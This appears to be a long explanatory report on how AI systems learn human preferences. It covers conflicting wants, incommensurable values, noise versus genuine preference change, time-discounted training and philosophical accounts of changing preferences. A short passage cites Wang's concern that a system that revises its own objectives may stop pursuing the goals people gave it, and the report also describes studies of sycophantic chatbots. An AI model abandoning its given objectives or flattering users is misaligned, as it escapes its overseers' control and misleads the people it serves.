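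If Alice's diet belongs to the long-run self and her craving to the short-run self, the burger's margin is 11(1 − λ) − 3λ = 11 − 14λ, so she orders the burger when λ is below about 0.79. At λ = ½ the margin is 4, half of 11 − 3 = 8, so adding and subtracting is the special case in which both selves have equal weight.

So far the dual-self model only describes what Alice does. An economist can turn it into a theory of welfare by taking u_L alone as the standard and treating choices that u_S dominates as mistakes. Salad is then better for Alice on Tuesday by 3. A veto gives the same result because Alice rejects the craving herself, whereas in the dual-self model the economist rejects it for her, whether or not she has any view about it.

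Choices in different situations could support the descriptive part of the model. If Alice orders the burger only when she can smell it, a falling λ is a plausible explanation. Brain measurements could help distinguish between two models that fit the same choices equally well. But, as Zhu says, we can't choose the welfare criterion by measurement. Someone could accept all the data and still hold that the short-run self is as much Alice as the long-run self. Taking u_L as the standard is easy to defend for smokers, most of whom say they want to stop. It is harder to defend for someone whose long-run self always wants to work and whose short-run self wants to see friends, because every evening out would count as a mistake.

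Sotala instead suggests, as a preliminary conjecture, that what people both want and like matters more than what they only want. Neuroscientists distinguish "wanting", which is closer to craving, from "liking", which is closer to how good something tastes, and different interventions can suppress one without affecting the other. On Sotala's view, a designer should find out whether Alice would enjoy the burger. If she would, her craving counts, even if it is brief.

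### Keeping the objectives apart

A designer can also keep the two wants separate. The learner then stores two numbers for each meal, one for the craving and one for the diet. The burger gets (11, 0) and the salad gets (0, 3). With these pairs, a system can discard any option that is worse than another in one respect and no better in the other. It would discard a cold burger at (6, 0) but keep the hot burger and the salad. Engineers call the remaining options Pareto optimal.

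*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how researchers used this method for liver transplants. They simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distances the organs travelled. They eliminated every rule that was worse than another on all these measures and left policymakers to choose among the rest. This works well as a first step, but it often eliminates too few options. Wang points out that in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, both options are Pareto optimal, since the cake is better in one respect. Alice's burger and salad would both remain options even if her craving were a thousand times stronger.

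A system that ranks the objectives can make a decision without an exchange rate between them. In a lexicographic order, the system compares options by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for reward functions of this kind. If Alice's diet comes first, her assistant orders salad, and it would choose a meal that was only slightly healthier over one she liked far more.

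We can't use gambles to put preferences ranked like this on a single scale. If Alice rejected every gamble that put her diet at risk, however small the risk and however good the burger, that would be evidence that she ranks her preferences this way. Few people treat a diet like this, although some may treat a religious food law like this. The designer's own values affect which objectives she lists and, if she ranks them, in what order.

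### Armstrong's synthesis

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a procedure that combines several of these rules to turn one person's contradictory preferences, held at roughly one time, into a single utility function. Armstrong had already shown with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, so he starts from how the person thinks. He uses the term *partial preference* for a comparison that someone makes within her own mental model of a situation, where one thing varies and everything else stays fixed, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. No fact about the world requires a designer to treat these comparisons as the person's real preferences, and Armstrong presents doing so as an assumption.

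The learner elicits partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions. Armstrong avoids long ones because they can give a person preferences she didn't already have. Each answer has a weight for how strong the preference is. The learner can ask the same question in several ways to get an average weight and see how much the answers vary. It then groups similar comparisons, extends them to situations the person hasn't considered, puts them on a common scale and, in most cases, takes their weighted sum.

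Preferences about preferences are applied next, and they raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. In Alice's case, a higher-order want of weight 4 reduces her craving from 11 to 7, so the burger wins on Tuesday by 4, the same result as counting the higher-order want as one more want. At weight 8 the two meals tie, and at weight 11 the craving disappears and salad wins by 3. A stronger higher-order want has no further effect, because weights can't fall below zero. So in this procedure a higher-order want vetoes the want it opposes whenever it is at least as strong, without a separate rule for vetoes.

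*Full toy model for preference learning* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") from a conveyor belt into bins, using a list of partial preferences about where each object should be. The robot dislikes seeing objects move along the belt towards the exit, but it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else. Because no preference connects these two groups of situations, the procedure gives them the same average value, so a blegg in some positions on the belt gets a positive value, which makes no sense. The robot also has a higher-order preference that only preferences about the bins should matter, and this removes the strange values. A person with a similar gap in her preferences might not have a higher-order preference that repairs it.

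The robot can also have preferences about the procedure itself, for example that it give less weight to answers that vary a lot. When a second robot joins the task, the first wants to do at least as well as its colleague, so the procedure uses a smoothed version of the lower of their two scores rather than their sum. People may have similar preferences about their own character. Someone who wants to be both honest and kind may not think extra honesty makes up for having no kindness.

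Armstrong calculated all of this on paper. He couldn't find a suitable machine learning agent for the example, so he specified the robot by hand and assumed that machine learning would correctly identify which differences between its answers were noise. The definitions were also still changing. He reports in *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* that his earlier method could give two options the same utility even though the only direct comparison between them favoured one. *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* has a note saying that its model is obsolete.

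The procedure's largest gap is at the start, because nobody can reliably read a person's mental models. Asking her questions is the obvious substitute, but a reader of the 2019 example pointed out that people struggle to rate things of very different value on a consistent scale, and don't realise it.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) presents a related way of asking the questions, in which a language model guides a user through a dialogue about her values and her answers inform the reward model. The paper assumes that people form their preferences in new situations by reflecting, so its method uses the kind of extended questioning that Armstrong wants to avoid. A designer has to choose between a quick answer that may be shallow and a considered answer that the conversation helped to create.

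Armstrong still aims for a single utility function, although he accepts that people don't have one. He expects that a powerful system with any other kind of goal would tend to change that goal over time, and he would rather start with an adequate utility function than find out what goal the system ends up with. This is a reason to give the system one number per outcome, but it doesn't show that the number accurately describes how much the person wants that outcome.

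### When two values have no common measure

Every calculation about Alice so far depends on measuring her craving and her diet in the same units. Some philosophers think no such units exist for certain choices. Their standard example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better than the other. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

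The test for this is to improve one option slightly. Suppose the student learns that he could be a little more useful to the Free French than he thought. He prefers joining on these terms to joining on the old terms, but he still has no preference between joining and staying with his mother. Now try to give each option a number u, where A is joining, A⁺ is joining on the better terms and B is staying:

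- He prefers A⁺ to A, so u(A⁺) > u(A).
- He has no preference between A and B, so u(A) = u(B).
- He has no preference between A⁺ and B, so u(A⁺) = u(B).

The two equations imply that u(A⁺) = u(A), which contradicts the inequality. So any set of numbers will either imply a preference he doesn't have or leave out one he does.

A minority of philosophers reply that one option is better, or that they are equal, and the student doesn't know which. Wang answers that the choice would still be hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. Someone who disagrees can say that the student still wouldn't know how much each of these matters. The dispute matters to a designer because better data might reveal the correct exchange rate between them, but only if there is one.

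Ordinary training data can't settle this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers generally make annotators choose one of two answers and don't let them say that the answers are incomparable. If the student faced such forced choices many times, he might pick A⁺ over A 95% of the time and choose at random between either of them and B. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward margins are 2.94, 0 and 0. No single reward function fits these margins, because if A⁺ and A each had the same reward as B, the margin between them would also be 0. But he would produce the same pattern if he did have a small preference and found it much harder to compare the war with his mother than to compare two versions of the war.

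Wang thinks an "incommensurable" button wouldn't help much, because few people can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. A learner could avoid the term by offering "no preference" as an answer and then asking about a slightly improved version of one option. This would separate incommensurability from indifference, but not from uncertainty.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments in which people show gaps in their preferences, and suggests representing such preferences with several numbers per option or with a range. Wang sketches a version of this idea, based on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. The system contains several reward models, each with a different but acceptable set of weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the system treats that option as the person's preference; otherwise, it classifies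 the choice as hard.

Suppose Alice's diet has a strength of 3, and the acceptable weights multiply it by anything from 1 to 5. At a weight of 1 the burger wins by 11 − 3 = 8, and at a weight of 5 salad wins by 15 − 11 = 4, so the choice is hard. If the restaurant adds free fries that she values at 1, the burger wins by 9 or loses by 3, and the choice is still hard, as the small improvement test requires. But if the weights range only from 1 to 3, the burger wins at every weight. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and the designer still has to decide which weights are acceptable.

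### Acting without a ranking

The assistant has to order something, and whichever meal it orders, it will behave as if that meal scored at least as high as the other. Defenders of a single number can reply that its designer may as well write the scores down. But writing them down doesn't make them facts about Alice. If her craving and her diet are incommensurable, an 8 for the burger reflects how the assistant chose between them, so the designer shouldn't add it to the 6 from Monday and the 5 from Wednesday as if all three measured what she wanted.

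An assistant can also act without any scores. For a choice like Lisbon or Barcelona for a holiday, Wang thinks picking at random is fine. But a series of random picks can leave a person worse off. Suppose Alice has no preference between a salad and a burger, whether or not the burger comes with fries, but prefers a burger with fries to one without. An assistant could swap her burger with fries for a salad, then swap the salad for a plain burger, which she likes less than what she had at first. It can avoid this by remembering the options it has turned down and never choosing anything worse than one of them.

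Sometimes a better option makes the exchange rate unnecessary. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers someone who is committed to both compassion and honesty but doesn't know how much of one to give up for the other. She can look more closely at the different ways of carrying out each action. There may be a way of telling the truth that is kinder than keeping quiet, and it is worth looking for one unless she is certain that none exists. Alice's assistant could look for a burger that satisfies her craving and is as good for her diet as the salad.

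For weightier choices such as the student's, a coin toss seems wrong. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in an interview with Oxford's student newspaper that AI systems must learn to recognise hard choices and present them to people (Cherwell, *Ruth Chang*, 2026). Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes the publicly funded project she leads on designing such systems. Wang objects that a system can't always hand over every hard choice. A self-driving car that returned control to the driver each time would be dangerous. The alternative is a system that resolves hard choices as people do, by reconsidering its own objectives. Wang knows of no technology that can do this, and doubts that anyone should want it, since a system that revises its objectives may stop pursuing the ones people gave it.

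An assistant that orders dinner has time to ask Alice what she wants. Chang thinks that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, she can commit to one option, and that the commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. So if Alice answers by committing to the diet, she gains a reason to choose salad. Suppose she said "no preference" last week and picks salad every time from now on. Her old answer was correct when she gave it, but a learner that averaged it with her new choices would underestimate how much she now prefers salad.

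## How can a learner tell a changed preference from a noisy answer?

A learner should set aside Alice's old answer only if her preference has changed, but often its only evidence is that she answered the same question differently on two days. Suppose an assistant asks her on Monday what she wants for dinner on Friday, and she picks salad. On Tuesday it asks again, and she picks a burger. The difference has at least four possible causes, and the learner should respond differently to each.

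| Cause | Example | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | She tapped the wrong picture | Average the answer with her others |
| New belief | She heard that the salads were making people ill | Keep her basic wants and update what it knows about her beliefs |
| Different context | She had skipped lunch when the question came | Record what she prefers in each context |
| Changed preference | She has stopped caring about her diet | Keep the old preference with its date and start a new record |

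Noise alone produces many reversals. If Alice has a fixed preference for salad and picks it 80% of the time, two of her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). So one reversal is weak evidence of a change. Suppose the learner starts with a 10% probability that her preference flipped overnight, so that she would now pick the burger 80% of the time. If she picks salad one day and a burger the next, that probability rises only to 31%.

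If Alice picks the burger three times in a row on Tuesday, the probability that her preference has changed rises to 88%. But this calculation allows only for noise and a changed preference. She would also pick the burger three times if she were hungry or had heard a rumour about the salad.

People reverse their answers often enough that noise is a serious possible explanation for a changed answer. In the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants favoured the same chatbot answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons. They agreed with themselves in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had originally called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. Someone whose preference never changed, but who picked her favourite only 71% of the time, would agree with herself in about 59% of comparisons, roughly the same rate as in the "slightly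 better" cases.

### Why choices don't reveal the cause

In the Bradley-Terry model, a weaker preference and more careless answers have the same effect on how often a person picks each option. If Alice used to pick salad over a burger 95% of the time and now picks it 81% of the time, she may care half as much about having salad, or she may be answering twice as carelessly. Carelessness can only move her choices towards 50%, so if she starts picking the burger most of the time and keeps doing so, there must be another cause.

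A person's choice could also change because a belief changed. Suppose Miriam values flu at −20 and believes a vaccine cuts her risk of it by 20 percentage points, which makes the vaccine worth 4 to her. She values the injection itself at −2, so she gets vaccinated. Next year she declines, perhaps because she has read that the vaccine cuts the risk by only 5 points, which makes it worth 1. But the vaccine would also be worth 1 if her belief stayed the same and she now valued flu at −5. The learner would see the same refusal either way. If her belief has changed, the learner should check whether what she read is true, and if her preference has changed, it should record that she minds flu less.

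A person may also have had no preference in the first place. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 cases from PRISM, a public dataset, in which the same person rated identical chatbot answers more than once and gave scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to people having no real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to failures in the rating process, such as not reading carefully, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view.

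They suggest excluding or downweighting answers of the first kind, which is sensible for greetings. But they treat stability over time as a mark of a genuine preference, so someone who had changed her mind would tend to fail the test. The test is better at finding answers a learner should ignore than changes it should follow.

### Asking about the same patients again

The most direct evidence on reversals comes from a study of moral judgments. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one was available. They described each patient by eight features:

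- number of child dependents
- years of life the transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- expected weekly working hours after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- chance of rejecting the kidney

Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, on average about 45 hours apart. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. In two of them, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and of the patients so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeated scenarios. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, and the analysis covers only them.

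*Response stability* is the share of times that a participant gave her usual answer to a repeated scenario:

> response stability = times she chose her more frequent answer / times she saw the scenario

Response stability is the share of showings in which a person gives her more common answer, so it can't fall below 0.5. Someone who chose patient A in eight out of ten showings has a stability of 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario. At 20%, two answers picked at random from a person's ten would disagree about 36% of the time.

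People's answers were less stable on scenarios they found difficult, meaning those in which their other choices implied nearly equal scores for the two patients. Their answers were also less stable if they considered many features or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise. But the link with difficulty doesn't establish this, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts that even someone whose preferences never change will flip her answers more often when the two options are nearly equal.

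The researchers' other measure, *model stability*, concerns how a person weighs the features. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then had pairs of these models predict 10,000 random comparisons. The measure corrects for agreement by chance:

> model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Two models would disagree somewhat even if the person hadn't changed, because each is based on only 60 noisy answers. But disagreement from noise shouldn't grow as the sessions get further apart. In the study, stability did fall with longer gaps, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

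The researchers then divided participants at the median of each measure. The 153 people who were unstable on both were harder to predict than the 147 who were stable on both. When each person had her own neural network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. With a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. (The paper's summary gives these figures as "5-16%", but they are differences between error rates, not relative increases.)

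For the group that was unstable on both measures, a network trained on the first, third or fourth session also made significantly more errors the further ahead it had to predict. A network trained on the second session showed the same trend, but it fell just short of significance.

These results suggest that some people really changed how they decided, but they don't show why. Many of the more consistent participants relied increasingly on their most important feature over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow the change if people worked out their views but perhaps ignore it if they were tired, and that choices alone can't show which happened.

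The participants were also laypeople judging imaginary strangers, over no more than about two weeks, and none of them had to live with the result. Cravings and habits affect what someone chooses for her own dinner but probably play little part in deciding who should get a kidney, so there is no reason to expect the 6–20% range to fit Alice.

### Using a chatbot for a month

Longer studies of AI users get closer to what people want for themselves, though most measure users' opinions of the AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of a chatbot. They altered the model's internal activity to make some versions act friendlier and more interested in a relationship with the user, and others colder. Participants talked to their version for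 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because users found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and the colder ones more engaging. Ratings of helpfulness barely changed. These ratings are averaged over so many people that noise can't plausibly explain the shift, so a developer who trains on first impressions will overestimate how much users value friendliness later on.

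But we can't tell from the ratings whether people's tastes had changed or the novelty had worn off. Participants' reported sadness when conversations ended moved in the opposite direction, rising each week, and it rose faster for the relationship-seeking versions. A learner that combined enjoyment and sadness at parting into a single measure of preference strength could miss both trends. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, which may explain part of it.

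*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of beliefs and choices changing together. In two of its experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather discuss it with a human stranger or an AI, and then talked for five minutes with one of the two, chosen at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Those who had talked to the AI also thought AI was more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected.

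Shi and colleagues describe this as a shift in preferences, but in this report's terms it could be entirely a change of belief. People may have wanted a supportive listener all along and found out that an AI was a better one than they had thought. A researcher could test this by asking people before and after the conversation, "If a human were just as supportive and just as unlikely to judge you, which would you choose?" If their answers stayed the same, the conversation would have changed only their beliefs.

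Shi and colleagues' longer study used data from a 28-day trial with 981 people, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them one of three kinds of task and either text or one of two voices. Participants became more inclined to talk to an AI about personal matters, and less inclined to talk to a human, only if their daily conversations were about personal topics. This change lasted longer than an impression from a single conversation, but it is also consistent with learning, because people who had discussed impersonal topics had found out little about how an AI handles personal ones.

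More frequent measurements help separate a trend from a temporary mood. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) recruited 1,400 American adults and assigned them to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, and the researchers measured their preference for AI over humans for personal advice each week. The group without AI filled in surveys only at the start and the end, so its responses can't show how much this preference varies from week to week without AI.

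### Training when preferences drift

The simplest way to allow for change is to train one model per session, as Keswani and colleagues did. Each model then has its own date, but it has to manage with very little data. Engineers can instead train one model on everything and give recent answers more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a version of direct preference optimization. In its reward-model form, their method minimises:

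> loss = − Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · ln P(answer chosen at tᵢ over answer rejected)

A learner can discount older answers by giving comparison i the weight γ^(T−tᵢ), where T is the present, tᵢ is when the person made the comparison, and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, an answer loses half its weight about every 14 steps. A sliding window is a cruder alternative that gives recent answers full weight and older ones none.

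Son and colleagues tested their method on artificial changes in preference. For example, they labelled earlier comparisons with one reward model and later ones with another that often disagreed with it. When most labels had flipped and the change came late in the data, their method beat standard training by as much as 20 percentage points. When the change was gradual, the advantage was about 10 points. Adding the date to the model's input made little difference in one test.

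The choice of γ depends on how much preferences have changed. The paper's theoretical result uses:

> γ = 1 − √( B / (d·T) )

Here B is an upper limit on the total change, d is the number of quantities that describe the preference, and T is the number of time steps. With 8 quantities, 100 steps and a limit of 2, γ is 1 − √(2/800) = 0.95. The theory assumes the designer knows B. In a simulation she can choose the amount of change, but with a real person she has to estimate it from the same answers that may contain noise.

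A more explicit approach treats the preference as a hidden quantity that develops over time and that each answer measures imperfectly:

> preference today = preference yesterday + change
>
> answer today = preference today + noise

After each answer, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards it. How far depends on how much the preference usually changes compared with the noise. If the variance of the daily change is half the variance of the noise, the learner eventually settles on moving halfway each time. If it is a tenth of the noise variance, the learner settles on about a quarter of the way. This gives recent answers more weight, but the weights now follow from stated assumptions about the person.

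*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) lists several models of this general kind from economics and political science. In some, preferences drift gradually. In regime-switching models, they jump from one state to another, as Alice's might if she gave up her diet overnight. In state-dependent models, what someone wants varies with conditions such as hunger, so a learner can attribute a reversal to the context without concluding that the person's preferences have changed for good.

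Repeated questions at different intervals can help a learner choose between these explanations. Suppose that answers have a noise variance of 4, that each day's mood adds a variance of 3 for that day only, and that the preference itself drifts with a variance of 1 per day. Then the average squared difference between two answers to the same question is:

- 2 × 4 = 8 within the same session
- 8 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 15 on consecutive days
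- 8 + 2 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 24 when they are ten days apart

Noise can make repeated answers differ at any interval, mood can make them differ once they are given on different days, and only drift makes them differ more as the interval grows. The kidney study suits this comparison because it repeated scenarios within and between sessions. The method assumes that people don't remember their earlier answers, and it can't separate a lasting change in belief from a lasting change in preference. Asking can also influence the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more because they had chosen it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

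Response times may also help. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues mathematically that they contain enough information about preference strength for a learner to adapt correctly to preferences it hasn't seen before. But Kaufmann and colleagues got no benefit from response times with real annotators, so the result may not hold in practice.

Even a good learner will react late to a changed preference. *PREFER* (2026), a system that adapts summaries of reviews to each reader, followed a simulated change in what the reader cared about, but with a lag, because it gets feedback only after producing a summary. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that some delay needn't cause many mistakes. If preferences switch a few times, an assistant that corrects itself after its first error following each switch makes mistakes roughly in proportion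 to the number of switches, while one that never uses feedback after acting can keep making them indefinitely. The proof assumes that the feedback after an error identifies the right action, so it doesn't cover noisy answers, such as those a person might give on a bad day.

### A real change and a bad day

Suppose the assistant asks Alice every evening how strongly she prefers salad to a burger for the next day. For ten evenings she answers 6. On the eleventh she answers −8, meaning that she prefers the burger by 8. The assistant moves its estimate halfway towards each new answer. Here is what happens if the change lasts, and what happens if she was just having a bad day:

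| Evening | Answer if the change lasts | Estimate | Answer if it was a bad day | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | −8 | −1 | −8 | −1 |
| 12 | −8 | −4.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 13 | −8 | −6.25 | 6 | 4.25 |

On the eleventh evening the two cases look identical, so the assistant switches to the burger in both. If the change lasts, the assistant has adapted immediately, but if Alice was having a bad day, it has ordered the wrong meal and will switch back the next evening.

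If the assistant weighted all the evenings equally, its estimate would fall only to 4.7 after the bad day, and it would still order salad. But after a real change, it would keep ordering salad until the eighth burger answer. As a compromise, it could move its estimate a quarter of the way towards each new answer. The estimate would then fall to 2.5 on the eleventh evening, which still favours salad, and to about −0.1 on the twelfth if the change lasts. Two bad days in a row would have the same effect. With any weighting, the assistant has to trade speed against caution, because it can't tell from the eleventh evening's number alone whether the preference has changed.

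A designer who gives recent answers more weight also assumes that the target is Alice's present preference. Even an accurate estimate of that preference doesn't establish that the system should follow it.

### What to record

The assistant could simply have asked Alice why her answer changed. A useful record of each answer has the date, the period that the want is about, its strength and the reason she gives. For her two answers about Friday's dinner, it might look like this:

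| Date of answer | Period it is about | Strength | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Friday's dinner | Salad by 6 | "I'm keeping to my diet" |
| Tuesday | Friday's dinner | Burger by 8 | "I heard the salads are making people ill" |

The date of each answer lets a learner compare answers given at different intervals and estimate how much of the variation is noise. The period each preference applies to helps the learner avoid seeing a change where there is none. If Alice wants salad on Friday and a burger on Saturday, she hasn't changed her mind. The strength of a preference helps the learner judge how surprising a reversal is, since people often reverse slight preferences. Repeating a few questions within a session would also help. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used datasets rarely contain a second rating of the same answer by the same person.

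Only Alice's stated reason could separate her belief about the salads from her preference, but people don't always describe their reasons accurately. In the kidney study, the participants with the most consistent answers tended to report using more features than their choices suggested. So the assistant should test the reason if it can. If the rumour is false, it can tell Alice so and ask again. If she goes back to salad, she never stopped caring about her diet.

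## Which of a person's changing preferences should decide?

Even if the assistant has separated the real changes from the noise, and knows what Alice prefers on each day and how strongly, it still has to order one meal. Her preferences don't depend on which meal it orders, since she will crave the burger on Tuesday either way. But in bigger decisions, a person's later preferences often depend on what she chooses.

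Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone wondering whether to marry. If she marries, she will adopt high ideals of marriage, find that her own marriage falls short, and prefer to be single. If she stays single, she will keep her less demanding standards and prefer to be married. In the numbers below, a positive value means she favours a life as a whole, a negative value means she is against it, and 0 means she is indifferent.

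| | Her attitude to married life | Her attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life she leads, she gives the other one the higher number.

### Two principles that conflict

Preference-satisfaction theorists tend to accept two principles about such cases. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The second, which Bykvist calls Dominance, is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the preferred life is better for her.

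He shows that the two can contradict each other. Change the first row of the table, so that if she marries she will be indifferent to married life (0) and against single life (−2). She now prefers marriage in both rows, and the argument runs as follows:

1. If she marries, she will be indifferent to her life, so married life is not good for her.
2. If she stays single, she will favour her life, so single life is good for her.
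3. A life that is not good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so married life is not better.
4. She would prefer married life whichever life she led, so by Dominance married life is better.

The argument relies only on whether she favours a life and which life she prefers. It doesn't compare how strong her attitudes are across the two lives, so better measurement wouldn't remove the contradiction.

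Bykvist gives up Dominance. He compares her attitude to married life if she were married with her attitude to single life if she were single. In the original case these are −2 and 6, so she is better off single, even though she will wish she had married. Bykvist argues that this doesn't ignore her regret, because the 6 is her attitude to her life as a whole, including any regret in it.

Economists might prefer to keep Dominance and drop the idea that a life can be good or bad in itself. Bykvist has two replies. Imagine someone who would detest both of two lives if she led the first, and love both if she led the second. She never prefers either to the other, so her preferences suggest that the lives are equally good, although she would be miserable in one and happy in the other. Dominance can also go round in a circle. Suppose a person is choosing between three cities:

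- In Lisbon, she would rank Oslo first, Lisbon second and Rome third.
- In Rome, she would rank Lisbon first, Rome second and Oslo third.
- In Oslo, she would rank Rome first, Oslo second and Lisbon third.

She would prefer Lisbon to Rome whether she lived in Lisbon or Rome, Rome to Oslo whether she lived in Rome or Oslo, and Oslo to Lisbon whether she lived in Oslo or Lisbon. By Dominance, Lisbon is better for her than Rome, Rome is better than Oslo, and Oslo is better than Lisbon.

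Another option is to use the preferences the person actually ends up with. Bykvist tests this on a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. By this rule, the better life is the one he leads, so he would have to know what he will choose before he could work out what to choose.

His own rule avoids this problem, but he assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, so the rule can't settle a conflict between Alice's preferences on Monday and her preferences on Tuesday. It also counts a life as better if the person leading it would be easier to please.

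### The pilot and the pill

A case from Dale Dorsey (2019), discussed at length in Yu's *Hidden Desires* (2022), makes this second feature look troubling. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests she needs, or a pill that permanently replaces her wish with an equally strong wish to be a pilot on Earth, which she already is. Most people think that, for her own sake, she should take the tests. But she would get what she wants either way, and want it equally strongly, so the preference-satisfaction account seems to imply that the two choices are equally prudent, meaning equally good for her. Philosophers call this the problem of prudential neutrality.

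This problem arises only for versions of the account that ignore wants a person has lost, such as concurrentism. If lost wants still count, becoming an astronaut satisfies the wish Faith has now and the pill frustrates it, so the tests are better for her.

Dorsey separates how well off Faith would be from what she has reason to do. Her reasons depend on what she wants now, and she doesn't now want to be a pilot on Earth, so she should take the tests even though the pill would leave her just as well off. It follows that nobody ever has a prudential reason to change what she wants. Yu finds this implausible, citing a man who badly wants to be taller. He can't grow, but he would be better off if he could come to want the height he has, and that seems a good reason to change what he wants.

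Yu suggests instead that Faith probably has desires that the story leaves out. She may want to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, or she may not want a drug to alter her mind. Suppose her wish to be an astronaut has strength 5 and her wish to keep that ambition has strength 3. The tests then give her 5 + 3 = 8 and the pill gives her 5 − 3 = 2.

A critic can change the pill so that it also gives Faith a new desire, of strength 3, to have lost her old ambition. The pill then scores 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. If the new desire had strength 6, the two options would tie, and Yu accepts that prudence would then be neutral. This seems right to me for trivial wants, as in Yu's example of a child who wants chocolate ice cream but could just as easily come to want vanilla and get that. But the calculation subtracts 3 for the wish to keep the ambition and nothing for the wish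 to be an astronaut, though the pill removes both. Yu could say that the pill frustrates the wish to keep the ambition at the moment it takes effect, while Faith still has that wish. Without an explanation like this, the two lost desires ought to be treated alike.

### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group that has to make a decision together. His aggregate utility solution gives each option a value:

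> V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · [ α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s) ]

Here, a is an option and s is a possible outcome, including what the person will value at each time. P(s | a) is the probability she now assigns to s if she chooses a. Uᵢ(s) is how much her self at time i values s, and αᵢ is the weight given to that self. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the utilities must all share a scale.

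Aneri currently assigns a utility of 3 to police work and 5 to conservation work. If she joins the police, her values will change and her utility for police work will rise to 10. If she chooses conservation, her utility for it will stay at 5. For simplicity, Pettigrew ignores her past and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α. Police work then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

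The formula uses only her present beliefs, but the utilities of all her selves. Pettigrew argues that this is fair to her other selves because they all aim to believe what is true. If her present beliefs account for all her evidence, including evidence about what she believes at other times, no other self can complain that she relies on them. Her selves have no similar shared aim for their values, so a future self who is a police officer could complain if only her present values counted.

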